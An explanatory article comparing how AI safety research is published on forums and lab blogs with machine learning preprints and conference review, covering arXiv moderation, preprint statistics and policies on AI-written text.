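# How AI safety's forum posts and lab write-ups compare with machine learning's preprints and conference papers

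## How results are published in machine learning and in AI safety

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, and most of today's artificial intelligence is built with it. AI safety is a smaller field that partly overlaps with machine learning. Its researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of their work concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

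Researchers in both fields publish a lot of work before it has been peer reviewed. Machine learning researchers post manuscripts on arXiv, a free online archive, and submit them to large conferences, while AI companies announce results on their own websites. Safety researchers use all of these routes, and also publish on the websites of evaluation organisations and on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Safety publishing should be judged against what machine learning researchers read every day, much of which, like a forum post, looks informal beside a refereed journal article.

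### One experiment, several routes

Suppose a team of three trains a small language model to deliberately give wrong answers to some arithmetic questions. They then build a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and find that it flags 90% of the deliberate errors. They finish writing up the result on the morning of Monday 15 September 2025.

**arXiv.** A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review or without it. Most machine learning preprints go to arXiv, whose moderators check that a submission belongs in the archive but do not referee it. Under the schedule in arXiv's *Availability of submissions*, a paper submitted by 14:00 Eastern time on a Monday normally goes public at 20:00 that evening, and subscribers get it in a mailing overnight. A paper submitted at 15:00 on a Thursday waits until Sunday evening. Moderation can delay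 a paper further. In the blog post *9th of July 2026* (2026), one submitter expected a preprint to appear the next day, but it was still on hold a few days later. If moderation doesn't delay the probe paper, anyone can read it online on the day the team finishes it.

Objecting is more awkward, because an arXiv page has no comment section. A critic can email the authors, complain on social media, or write a blog post and send arXiv a trackback, a notice that a web page refers to a paper. arXiv explains in *Trackbacks* that, because of spam, it puts these notices through a semi-automated editorial process before displaying them. Readers can also ask questions and comment directly on arXiv papers at Stanford's *alphaXiv*, a separate site. Apart from the trackback links, none of this criticism appears on the arXiv page.

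For *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people, mostly academics, who work on AI or human-computer interaction. Nine described preprinting as a community norm. Five put all their papers on a preprint server, and two had never posted any. Several had moved from posting after acceptance to posting earlier. A doctoral student in language processing recalled that ACL, the main conference in that area, used to forbid authors to post or tweet about a paper for two months before submission, and had recently dropped the rule. Fifteen interviews are too few to estimate a rate for the whole field, but they show that preprinting has become ordinary.

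**Conferences.** Computer scientists publish reviewed work at conferences far more than in journals. The big general machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The organisers assign each submission to several reviewers and an area chair, who is a more senior researcher. According to ICML, the area chair weighs the paper against earlier work and recommends acceptance or rejection. Reviewing takes place on the website OpenReview, where NeurIPS (2026) requires authors, reviewers and chairs to have a profile.

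Suppose the team submits to ICLR 2026. The abstract was due on 19 September 2025 and the paper on 24 September. Reviewers had from 10 to 31 October to write their reviews, chairs spent the first ten days of November chasing late ones, and authors received their reviews on 11 November. Authors, reviewers and chairs then discussed the papers until 2 December, with the decision still to come. If the experiment had taken ten days longer, the team would have missed the deadline. ICLR's next deadline was 25 September 2026, though other conferences had deadlines in between.

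In return for the wait, the team gets reviewers who are assigned to read the paper. The reviewers do not sign their reports, and the authors hide their names too. ICLR rejects without review any paper that reveals who wrote it. Preprints weaken this anonymity, since a reviewer may already have seen the paper with its authors' names. *A more open process*, by the organisers of ICLR's blog-post track, calls reviewing papers already on arXiv "an overwhelmingly common practice". Zhou and colleagues cite a survey in which more than a third of reviewers at two leading computer science conferences admitted searching online for their assigned papers.

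Outsiders can see part of the peer review process. ICLR shows submissions and reviews on OpenReview, including those for rejected papers, and has also taken public comments there. It tells authors that they should be willing to have their names publicly attached to a paper whether or not it is accepted. The system also depends on OpenReview keeping identities confidential, which it failed to do during the 2026 round. According to ICLR (2026), a malicious user scraped and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions, and reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment immediately followed.

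**Company websites.** If the three work for an AI company, the company might publish the probe result in a company release, which could be an announcement, a technical report or a system card (a document describing a model's tests and risks). The company chooses the date, often the day it launches the model, and customers, journalists and competitors read the text within hours. A safety team at the same company might instead publish a lab write-up on the company's research site. An evaluation organisation such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, might also publish a lab write-up. Colleagues may have criticised the draft, but an outside critic usually has to publish the objection somewhere else. In a 2018 survey of existing outlets, the AI Alignment Forum's developers listed the OpenAI blog and the DeepMind Safety Research blog among those that hosted alignment research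 but were not set up for discussion between the people working on it.

LessWrong is a public discussion site that began with a focus on rational thinking and now carries a lot of writing about AI. The Alignment Forum is a smaller site that runs on the same software and database. If a team includes an Alignment Forum member, its post appears there immediately and the software copies it to LessWrong, where non-members can comment. A team without a member can post on LessWrong and hope that a member or an administrator promotes the post, or submit it to the Alignment Forum and wait, perhaps a few days, for a decision.

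Readers can post objections directly under the claim. Someone who thinks the probe has merely learned to recognise hard questions can say so an hour after publication, and anyone who scrolls down will see the comment and any reply. Readers also vote on posts and comments, and the total, called karma, affects how visible each one is. The Alignment Forum keeps its own karma count, separate from LessWrong's. But no organiser assigns anyone to read a post, so it goes unanswered if nobody qualified happens to be interested.

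### Why the Alignment Forum's founders chose a forum

The Alignment Forum opened in beta on 10 July 2018 and officially launched on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which had existed since about 2015. Its developers, Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock, came from the team behind LessWrong. They wrote in the launch FAQ that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal. Now that the internet existed, a forum with its "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" seemed a more promising way to help the field form good standards and methods.

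The speed is clear from the eight weeks above. The launch FAQ doesn't define "more comprehensive", but the team's 2021 update, the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, comes closer. It lists immediate publication, easy sharing and a "distributed rating of quality", which it calls peer review, putting that term in quotation marks. On this account, votes and comments from many readers replace reviews by a few assigned referees.

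The Alignment Forum's founders were careful about whom they admitted as peers. The forum had about 50 to 100 members, drawn from organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and from their collaborators. By 2021 the administrators were telling professional alignment researchers that their job alone did not qualify them for membership. Anyone can read the forum, but posting there is fairly restricted, which LessWrong partly makes up for.

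The forum was also meant to serve purposes that journals don't. It was meant to help newcomers learn the field, and the rule of thumb was that people could post anything they would bring up with a colleague in the lab or at a research workshop. When the developers asked 34 beta users what they wanted to read, new theoretical research scored 4.4 out of 5, new machine learning research 4.2, and informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions 4.1. The same users' forecasts of their own activity worked out to about three comments for every post. Forum posts can therefore range from finished experiments to passing thoughts, all in the same format.

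### Two views of the result

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that mainstream AI has to a meaningful degree built institutions for checking claims: public benchmarks, reproducibility checklists, the habit of releasing code and data, and peer review that is "rigorous (if imperfect)". He thinks safety research needs stricter checks because its claims concern rare and possibly irreversible failures, yet it has hardly any institutionalised independent verification, meaning replication, audit or testing by people other than the authors. In a pilot study, he coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim.

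That zero is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from ten papers assessed by a single coder, and Navaie reports a confidence interval that runs up to 27.8%. More importantly for this comparison, all ten were alignment papers, so he has no equivalent figure for mainstream research, and elsewhere in the paper he lists "limited independent verification" among the usual features of mainstream AI research too. His argument that safety work ought to meet a higher standard could be right even if safety work already does as well as the rest of machine learning.

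The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for alignment research, began inviting selected papers in 2026. Its organisers say forums and preprint servers avoid the delays of journals and conferences, but do so "at the expense of quality certification and institutional legitimacy". In their later plan for the journal, they describe the feedback on informally reviewed work as "extremely uneven and illegible", with deep expert review often missing for all but the most popular pieces. An outsider, such as a funder or a researcher in a neighbouring field, cannot easily tell which posts an expert has checked.

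Defenders of the forums can reply that conference review isn't especially careful either. The Alignment Journal's organisers call the conferences' reviewers "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated", and Zhou and colleagues found that flaws in peer review were among their interviewees' reasons for preprinting. Forum critics choose papers that interest them, can reply the same day and leave their arguments where later readers will find them. The new journal plans to adopt some of this by announcing submissions publicly so that researchers can nominate themselves as reviewers. Its organisers regard a reviewer's own interest as "a very powerful driver of useful reviews" and a major advantage of forums and social media. The journal also requires authors, with some exceptions, to post a preprint before review starts.

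Few people dispute that forums are faster than conferences. There is disagreement about whether ordinary posts get competent criticism as well as famous ones, and whether an author has to act on a good objection. Conference organisers can at least reject a paper if its author doesn't.

### Comparing like with like

The Alignment Journal's organisers put preprints, organisations' technical reports and forum posts together in one category, informally reviewed research. Arguments about safety publishing often lose sight of that grouping and set the forums against the best reviewed work in machine learning. A like-for-like comparison takes work at the same stage and from the same kind of author, which gives these pairs:

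| Safety research | Machine learning counterpart | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post that reports a result | Preprint by an individual or small team | No assigned reviewer; the authors decide when it is ready |
| Lab write-up | Company release about a capability | The publisher decides what to disclose and has a stake in how it looks |
| Safety paper accepted at a conference | Other machine learning paper accepted at a conference | Assigned reviewers and an area chair passed it |

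Comparing AI safety forum posts with accepted machine learning papers changes both the field and the stage of publication, so it can't show which one accounts for a difference. Suppose someone finds that 5 of 20 forum posts and 15 of 20 accepted NeurIPS papers come with working code. Before concluding that safety researchers are careless about code, they would also need to count accepted safety papers and machine learning work at the same stage as the forum posts. The figures below are invented.

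| Papers or posts with code, out of 20 | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts (safety, unreviewed) | 5 | 5 |
| Preprints (machine learning, unreviewed) | 6 | 14 |
| Accepted safety papers | 14 | 6 |
| Accepted machine learning papers | 15 | 15 |

In case A, AI safety is one item behind machine learning at each stage, and the other nine items of the ten-item gap come from comparing unreviewed work with reviewed work. In case B, the difference between fields accounts for nine items and the difference between stages accounts for one. Someone who counted only the first and last rows would get 5 and 15 in both cases.

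Even a real difference in quality between the stages would not prove that reviewers improve papers, because the accepted papers may already have been better than the rejected ones when they were submitted.

The pairs are not exact matches. Many preprints are also conference submissions, and authors who expect peer review may write more carefully than someone who is writing only for a forum. Lab write-ups come from nonprofit evaluators as well as from companies with a product to sell. Accepted safety papers are also a selected group. The Alignment Journal's organisers say that conferences serve conceptual and theoretical alignment work badly, so some researchers who do that work may never submit it. Readers also can't tell from a document's format whether it has been reviewed. ICLR's blog-post track sends blog posts to reviewers through OpenReview, while an arXiv paper in conference formatting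 may not have been reviewed.

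## How much research is read before anyone reviews it

The team with the probe could have put its paper on arXiv in September and waited until November for a first review. Finding out how many machine learning researchers do this requires matching a conference's papers to their arXiv copies, then comparing the date each paper went public with the date the conference told its authors the decision. Two teams have published detailed counts of this kind, but both counts are now old.

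### Preprints before the decision

Sutton and Gong (2017), in *Popularity of arXiv.org within Computer Science*, started from 82,427 papers that 63 selective computer science conferences had published since 2007. They matched a conference paper to an arXiv paper if the titles were identical and the author lists shared at least one word. All 25 matches they checked by hand were correct, and they estimated that the method found 94% of the papers with an arXiv copy. They took most of the decision dates from conference websites, but for ICML 2017 they used the email Sutton had received about his own submission.

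In 2017, 204 of ICML's 427 papers, or 48%, were on arXiv before the acceptance decision. The shares were similar at two conferences in theoretical computer science, with 50% at STOC (the Symposium on Theory of Computing) and 45% at SODA (the Symposium on Discrete Algorithms). The practice was much rarer elsewhere in computer science. At SIGIR, a conference on information retrieval, none of that year's 77 papers were on arXiv before the decision.

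Conference rules probably explain some of the variation. ACL, the language-processing conference, required authors to declare any arXiv preprint when they submitted, and it rejected papers without review if they hadn't. STOC encouraged its authors to post full versions. Only 9% of the ACL papers were on arXiv before the decision, though 46% ended up there, so an arXiv copy doesn't prove that people could read a paper before its reviewers had finished.

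These figures cover only accepted papers, because most conferences keep rejected submissions confidential. ICLR makes them public, so Wang, Peng and colleagues could include them in *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021). They collected 5,527 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2020 and found an arXiv paper with the same title for 1,158 of them. Authors had posted 948 of those before the decision, which is 82% of the matched papers but only 17% of all submissions.

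The 17% is probably too low, because authors sometimes rename a paper after a rejection, and a search by title misses renamed papers. The 82% may be too high. The share for the 2020 round was 91%, but the search ended on 18 February 2020, about two months after that year's decisions, so authors who wait for a decision before posting had little time to post.

*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) reports that ICML received 1,676 submissions in 2017 and 12,107 in 2025. The study tested whether authors can predict which of their own papers will attract citations, so it had to account for the head start that an early preprint gives. Of the ICML 2023 submissions examined, more than a quarter were on arXiv before the submission deadline, and more than half were there before their authors received reviews. Roughly as many were posted during review as before the deadline.

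The share for the whole conference may be lower. Su and colleagues analyzed citations for only the 1,527 of 6,538 submissions that they could find in the database Semantic Scholar, which wouldn't include manuscripts that were never made public.

More recent figures exist, but they count arXiv copies regardless of when they were posted. Ritzert (2026) needed papers in a machine-readable format for *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, so he checked how many of the NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML papers in Semantic Scholar had an arXiv version. For 2022 to 2024, about 80% did.

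| Count | Papers covered | On arXiv at any time | On arXiv before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and Gong, ICML 2017 | 427 accepted | 65% | 48% |
| Sutton and Gong, STOC 2017 | 98 accepted | 64% | 50% |
| Sutton and Gong, SODA 2017 | 182 accepted | 57% | 45% |
| Sutton and Gong, ACL 2017 | 290 accepted | 46% | 9% |
| Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2017–2020 | 5,527 submitted | 21% | 17% |
| Su and colleagues, ICML 2023 | Submissions, accepted or not | – | Over 50%, before reviews arrived |
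| Ritzert, three conferences, 2022–2024 | Conference papers in Semantic Scholar | 79–84% | – |

A fair guess is that about half of the papers at a big machine learning conference are now public before their authors see a review. This guess relies on one count from 2023. The rows of the table don't form a trend, because some cover accepted papers and others cover all submissions.

Making a paper public doesn't guarantee that people read it, but citations give a rough idea of readership, and they show that people don't wait for a conference's approval. In Su and colleagues' data, 22 submissions to ICML 2023 had more than 150 citations by November 2024, and seven of those had been rejected or withdrawn. Some of the seven may have been accepted by another conference in the meantime. Across all the sciences, preprints reach readers 14 months earlier on average, according to *Is preprint the future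 of science?* (Xie, Shen and Wang, 2021).

### How many preprints pass review in the end

Estimates of how many preprints are later published in peer-reviewed venues differ widely. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) puts the share at about 77% for computer science papers posted to arXiv between 2008 and 2017. Xie and colleagues put it at 41% for preprints in general, a figure that Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) repeat as "around 40%" in *Hidden Secrets in the arXiv*.

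The two counts cover different fields. Computer scientists mostly write for conferences with fixed deadlines and post the same manuscript on arXiv, while a general count of preprints includes disciplines with other publishing habits.

The share of preprints counted as published also depends on how they are matched to their published versions. A search for identical titles found that 66% of the computer science preprints had appeared in a reviewed venue. A deep learning model trained to recognise papers whose titles had changed added another 11 percentage points, bringing the total to 77%.

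The age of the preprints probably matters too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers posted 1,000 preprints ten years ago and another 1,000 this year, and that 770 from each group eventually pass review. If only 50 of this year's have passed so far, a count made now would find 820 published papers out of 2,000, or 41%. The computer science count stops at 2017, so its preprints had years to get published. Xie and colleagues covered the first thirty years of arXiv, and the latest preprints in that period had much less time.

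The higher figure, 77%, suits machine learning better, but it still means that nearly one in four computer science preprints had no reviewed version that anyone could find. It also describes preprints from before the recent surge in preprints. ArXiv now publishes more than 20,000 a month across all subjects, according to Pennekamp and colleagues.

### Why researchers don't wait

Most of the 15 academics whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed gave practical reasons for posting preprints. Thirteen mentioned visibility. A doctoral student said that papers get lost when a whole conference's papers come out at once, so he advertises his beforehand. Another called arXiv a kind of insurance, because people writing in a fast-moving area cite the work that is already available, and an author whose paper appears a year later never recovers those citations.

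Interviewees often mentioned the fear of being scooped. One remembered two very similar papers appearing on arXiv two days apart, and thought that either team would have lost its claim to the idea if it had waited to post. Junior researchers also need something to show employers while a paper is under review.

The other reasons for preprinting came from dissatisfaction with review at conferences and journals. Seven interviewees complained that review takes too long, and eleven that it is poor or too strict. An associate professor had spent two years on a paper that reviewers rejected after asking for minor revisions. One assistant professor said she'd preprint work she found interesting even if reviewers might reject it, because she thought it should still be part of the discussion.

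Ten of the same 15 interviewees worried about the lack of quality control on preprints, and a professor with more than 30 years in research said there was "a lot of garbage on arXiv". The assistant professor who would preprint her own interesting work resented having to cite preprints she thought most reviewers would have rejected. But only three interviewees thought reviewed papers were generally better. Eight said neither kind was better by default. One student had stopped looking through conference proceedings and chose papers by how relevant they were to him.

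Four of the 15 worked only on human-computer interaction, and Zhou and colleagues recruited most of the group by direct email, so the proportions may not hold for machine learning as a whole. Still, at least some machine learning researchers already judge the quality of papers in their own field for themselves. Having to do this is the usual complaint about forum posts.

### Company releases

An academic who posts a preprint has usually submitted it to a conference or plans to, but a company can publish a result without ever submitting it for review. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its own models, which it had not released. arXiv publishes roughly that many papers a day across all subjects.

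Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. According to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026), OpenAI says the results without such a proof could contain errors. Mathematics is the easy case because an expert can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. But checking 722 manuscripts would occupy many experts, and readers got all the manuscripts at once.

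Company research is also cited unusually often. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It divided credit for each paper by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI, with half the citations. On that basis, the companies had 1,527 papers averaging 78 citations each, and the universities had 3,578 averaging 22. In safety and reliability research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had far more total citations than any of the universities.

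A few famous papers can change these averages a lot. OpenAI's average was 278 citations, but the data left out the roughly 13,000 citations to its 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. Including them would raise the average to about 480. Many company papers also go through conference review. Strauss and colleagues did not separate these from the rest, so their figures show that people cite company research heavily, but not how much of it referees had reviewed.

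OpenAlex, a commonly used open index of research papers, held nothing from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected the company's papers from its website. They left out system cards, so neither average includes them.

### The same question for safety research

The ICML and ICLR counts compare posting dates with decision dates, but no count of safety research does. The available figures for safety research cover the number of documents and where they appeared, and they depend heavily on what the counters chose to include.

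Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) made the best-known comparison of forum posts with preprints in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, about three posts for every paper, but they gathered the two sets differently. They took every forum post except those tagged as events. For arXiv, they started with a bibliography that others had compiled in 2020, added papers from two more bibliographies, a newsletter and their own reading, and dropped any that were not about alignment.

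They suspected that their collection was missing recent papers, because the number of arXiv papers in it fell sharply after 2019 while the number of forum posts kept climbing. So they trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment researchers cite, ran it over arXiv's artificial intelligence section, and added the 4,621 papers with high scores. With those included, arXiv has more than twice as many documents as the forum. Given one paper of each kind, the classifier would score the alignment paper higher only about three times in four, so some of the additions surely don't belong. Still, whether arXiv or the forum has more documents depends on the method used.

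Either ratio also counts every document equally, whether it is a finished experiment or a passing thought. If a researcher writes five short forum posts during a project and then one arXiv paper covering all of it, the project adds five documents to the forum's count and one to arXiv's. Kirchner and colleagues add that people often cross-post or announce reports and blog articles on the Alignment Forum, so a single piece of work can appear twice in such a collection.

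Leaving out the forums distorts the picture in the other direction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed publications in November 2023 for combinations of terms such as "machine learning" and "safe". It added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, some of them on arXiv, and kept 383 papers after screening. It acknowledges that this method omits the discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and covers arXiv only in part.

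The omission changes what the field appears to study. The largest group of papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh deals with noisy data and outliers. The largest cluster in Kirchner and colleagues is work on the conceptual and formal foundations of alignment. They also found that theoretical work tends to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. The reviewed literature does mostly deal with practical faults in current systems, so someone who read nothing else would conclude that safety researchers as a whole do too.

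Even so, AI safety's share of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS. A team found this in 2026 by using a language model to sort all 55,794 papers the three conferences had accepted since 2019 into four classes, based on their titles and abstracts. The model put 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, under AI safety, meaning work on advanced AI systems and misalignment. Fairness and ethics formed a separate class, as did truthfulness, reliability and explainability. The team admits that the borders between the classes are fuzzy, and an abstract can make a paper sound more or less concerned with safety than it is.

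The team also searched the first pages and acknowledgements of these papers for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model confirm each hit. About a quarter of the papers whose text the team could retrieve had such a link (about 600 of roughly 2,300). The count was five of nine papers in 2019 and 150 of 954 in 2026. The real share must be somewhat higher, because the list was incomplete and the search could miss a credit deep in an appendix. Even so, most of the growth comes from researchers with no known tie to the organisations people usually mean by "the safety community". The record of accepted safety papers is therefore weak evidence about the habits of people who post on the Alignment Forum.

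Some subjects barely appear at the conferences. The 2,328 papers include nine on control, which means keeping an AI system safe even if it is working against its developers, and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, with none on control and one on model organisms. It counted papers that were on a company's website or whose first author worked there, but not research that a company had published in other forms, so it would have missed a lab write-up on either subject.

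A wider definition of AI safety gives a much larger count. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, from a project that tracks research worldwide, counts about 30,000 safety-related articles between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. The three-conference count for 2019 to 2022 is 114. ETO includes every kind of outlet, as well as topics such as algorithmic fairness and gender bias that the conference count classes elsewhere. Both numbers can be right, but neither works as a denominator for forum posts.

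The closest thing to a count by review stage is in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a survey of AI agent security, which lies on the border between AI safety and ordinary computer security. Chen, Wang and colleagues collected 50 papers, of which 37 were preprints, ten had passed peer review and three were lab publications. They used the reviewed version of a paper whenever they found one, so the 37 preprints are papers for which they found no reviewed version. Many were probably still waiting for a decision, since 31 of the 50 papers date from 2025 and the search ended in March 2026. Chen and colleagues still had to rely on these preprints, and they treated any claim that rested on only one as provisional.

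## What is checked before a preprint, forum post or company write-up appears

A new preprint or forum post has passed only the hosting site's checks. On arXiv, these are endorsement and moderation. LessWrong's administrators look at a newcomer's first post. A company decides what to put on its own website.

### Getting permission to submit to arXiv

arXiv requires an endorsement before an author submits a first paper in a subject category. If nobody on the probe team has posted in machine learning before, one of them has to find an established arXiv author to vouch for them. The endorser needs a certain number of papers in the area, and arXiv counts only those submitted between three months and five years ago. It recommends asking someone who knows the author personally, such as a thesis adviser, and discourages mass emails to strangers. The author sends the endorser a six-character code,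 and the endorser enters it on a form and says yes or no.

arXiv doesn't ask much of endorsers. They should know the person or see the paper, and check that it suits the subject area. They should turn down an author who is unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field. But arXiv tells them that it doesn't expect them to read the paper in detail or verify that it is correct.

Until January 2026, an email address at a university or research institute was usually enough to skip arXiv's endorsement step. arXiv stopped accepting the address on its own to slow the growing number of fraudulent submissions. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, authors may now get an automatic endorsement if they have an institutional address and have also claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. Everyone else needs a person to endorse them. The change probably matters most to students and independent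 researchers, many of whom have no earlier paper to claim.

### What arXiv's moderators refuse

Moderators then look at every submission. They are volunteers with the highest degree in their subject, usually a doctorate. They can move a paper to a different category, but they can't give its authors feedback.

arXiv's moderators don't referee papers, but they can decline one for lacking originality, novelty or significance, or for plagiarism, falsified content or serious misrepresentation of data. The rules don't require moderators to rerun experiments or work through proofs, so they would have to notice falsified content or misrepresented data from reading the manuscript.

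arXiv rejects many submissions because of the type of document they are. *Policies for specific content types* lists opinion pieces, research proposals, course projects, undergraduate research, workshop summaries and "very short work" among the things arXiv typically rejects, and says that articles should be complete final drafts. Much of what appears on the Alignment Forum would be rejected on those grounds alone.

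A researcher who finds a mistake in an arXiv paper can submit a "comments-on" paper, which doesn't have to be a complete article but otherwise goes through the same moderation as any other submission. Each critic can submit only one comment on a given paper and must add any later points by revising that comment. The original authors may post a reply under the same conditions.

In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced an extra rule for computer science. A review article, which surveys existing research, or a position paper, which argues for an opinion, must pass peer review at a journal or conference before its authors submit it. They must also send proof, and The Decoder and 404 Media both report that arXiv says it will probably reject papers without it. arXiv acted because it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, which language models had made easy to produce. 404 Media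 adds that arXiv presented the change as firmer enforcement of old rules, because it had previously taken such papers only occasionally, when they were of academic interest and came from researchers it knew.

A paper reporting an experiment can go on arXiv before it is peer reviewed. A position paper arguing that advanced AI systems would resist being switched off must now be reviewed first. Either could go on LessWrong the day it was finished.

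### AI-written papers and the limits of moderation

arXiv permits authors to write with the help of AI. They must report significant use, and every author takes responsibility for whatever the tool produced. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, set out the penalty for people who don't check the output. As 404 Media reported, they face a one-year ban, after which a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. The evidence has to be incontrovertible, such as references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Dietterich's reasoning was that after such a slip "we can't trust anything in the paper".

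arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat milder version to CERN Courier (2026). arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work after the suspension only in some cases, he said, and typically drops the requirement after three such papers. It looks for suspect papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can report any that get through. Rejection rates have risen, and the number of papers held back for closer inspection has risen faster.

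It is unclear how much this screening catches. "We have a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms," said Abalkina, a researcher who studies abuse of preprint servers, in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. She still welcomed the ban on authors who submit AI content as a measure against paper mills, which sell fabricated papers. The same article mentions a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references in posted papers. Invented references are among the easiest faults to find, because anyone can search for the title. Screening that misses some of these is unlikely to catch a mistake in an experiment's design.

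arXiv's moderators are also short of time. The site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when it also received almost 9,000 support tickets (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting people to two new submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration could get round it by taking turns. A small safety team is unlikely to reach the limit.

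### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Anyone may submit a post to LessWrong, but administrators review posts by people who haven't posted or commented before. Once they approve a user, that user's later posts go live without review, except that administrators continue to check posts from a small number of users. Otherwise, the moderators mostly respond to problems they notice and seldom write rules in advance.

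AI-written text is an exception. The first version of *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* told users who wrote with AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or an hour for a 3,000-word post. They also had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. First-time writers could not use AI text at all. The moderators later admitted that the style rule had in practice banned all AI text, and that they had enforced it fairly consistently against newcomers but very inconsistently against everyone else.

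*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced most of LessWrong's earlier policy on language models in 2026. Text that a language model wrote or substantially revised now has to go in a marked block that names the model. Authors don't have to mark text that a model only lightly edited, or facts and arguments that they found with a model's help and then put in their own words. An automatic detector scores each post and rejects those above a threshold. This check now covers approved users as well as new ones, and the moderators said they would lower the threshold.

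LessWrong is stricter than arXiv about AI-written text. arXiv lets authors post it if they report it and take responsibility for it. LessWrong's moderators want a post to be testimony that tells readers what the author believes and how confidently, so a model's wording shouldn't make a claim sound more certain than the author is.

A good detector score doesn't mean that a post is right, since a false claim in ordinary human prose would presumably get one too. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, objected to the new policy because he often dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose and edits the result. He read the rule as requiring him to label several of his popular posts as AI-written. The moderators answered that the four posts he linked to had all scored zero on the detector and were fine.

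LessWrong is more open than arXiv about what it rejects. In *A letter to the Editor*, a new member describes reading the moderators' comments on rejected posts to learn what the site doesn't accept, and being surprised at how many they had rejected as AI-written. arXiv treats submissions as confidential, so outsiders can't study its rejections in the same way.

LessWrong also normally requires an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, to have a human collaborator who puts real thought into the post and vouches for it. The moderators make an exception for an agent that has information few people know and has thought through its belief that publishing the information would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

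A member or administrator of the Alignment Forum can promote an outsider's post to it. This is the closest that either the Forum or arXiv comes to having an expert decide that a piece of research deserves attention. Members' own posts skip this step, whereas arXiv moderates every paper, even from authors who have already posted many.

### Company research blogs

OpenAI started its Alignment Research Blog in December 2025 for work that is too early, too narrow or too fast-moving for a full paper. The opening post, *Hello World*, compares the blog to a lab notebook and promises that its posts will be "rigorous research contributions" and will strive for technical soundness. An OpenAI researcher explained on LessWrong that much of the company's safety work had no suitable place to be published, because it was often too short or informal for the main OpenAI blog and most of the company's researchers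 weren't on LessWrong.

The opening post sets a technical standard but doesn't say who applies it. It mentions no internal reviewer or outside reader, and it gives early feedback as a reason for publishing, which suggests that OpenAI expects some of the checking to happen afterwards. Colleagues may well read the drafts, but a reader of the blog can't tell whether they did, or whether they looked for errors or only for trade secrets. The standard also can't mean the same thing for every post. The blog's front page, which calls its contents "Informal updates from the OpenAI team", lists a method for finding useful test data alongside an essay by Jakub Pachocki calling for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

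Google DeepMind's safety researchers post most of their informal work directly to LessWrong or the Alignment Forum rather than to a separate site. They also have a blog on Medium, which they use mostly to announce finished papers to readers who don't have time for the full text. When OpenAI's blog launched, one of them argued on LessWrong that a company site does little for readers and mainly attaches the company's brand to research, which gives the research more reach whether or not it is any good. Anthropic, which had a research blog of this kind before OpenAI did, evidently sees more value in one. Someone who had worked on a DeepMind paper also mentioned Google's internal restrictions on publication. These show that the company controls what its researchers release, but a company can approve a document without checking its results.

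Company releases about capabilities, like safety write-ups, don't go through an outside check before they appear. Under arXiv's new limit, one person would need 30 years to submit OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts.

### Should forum posts go on arXiv as well?

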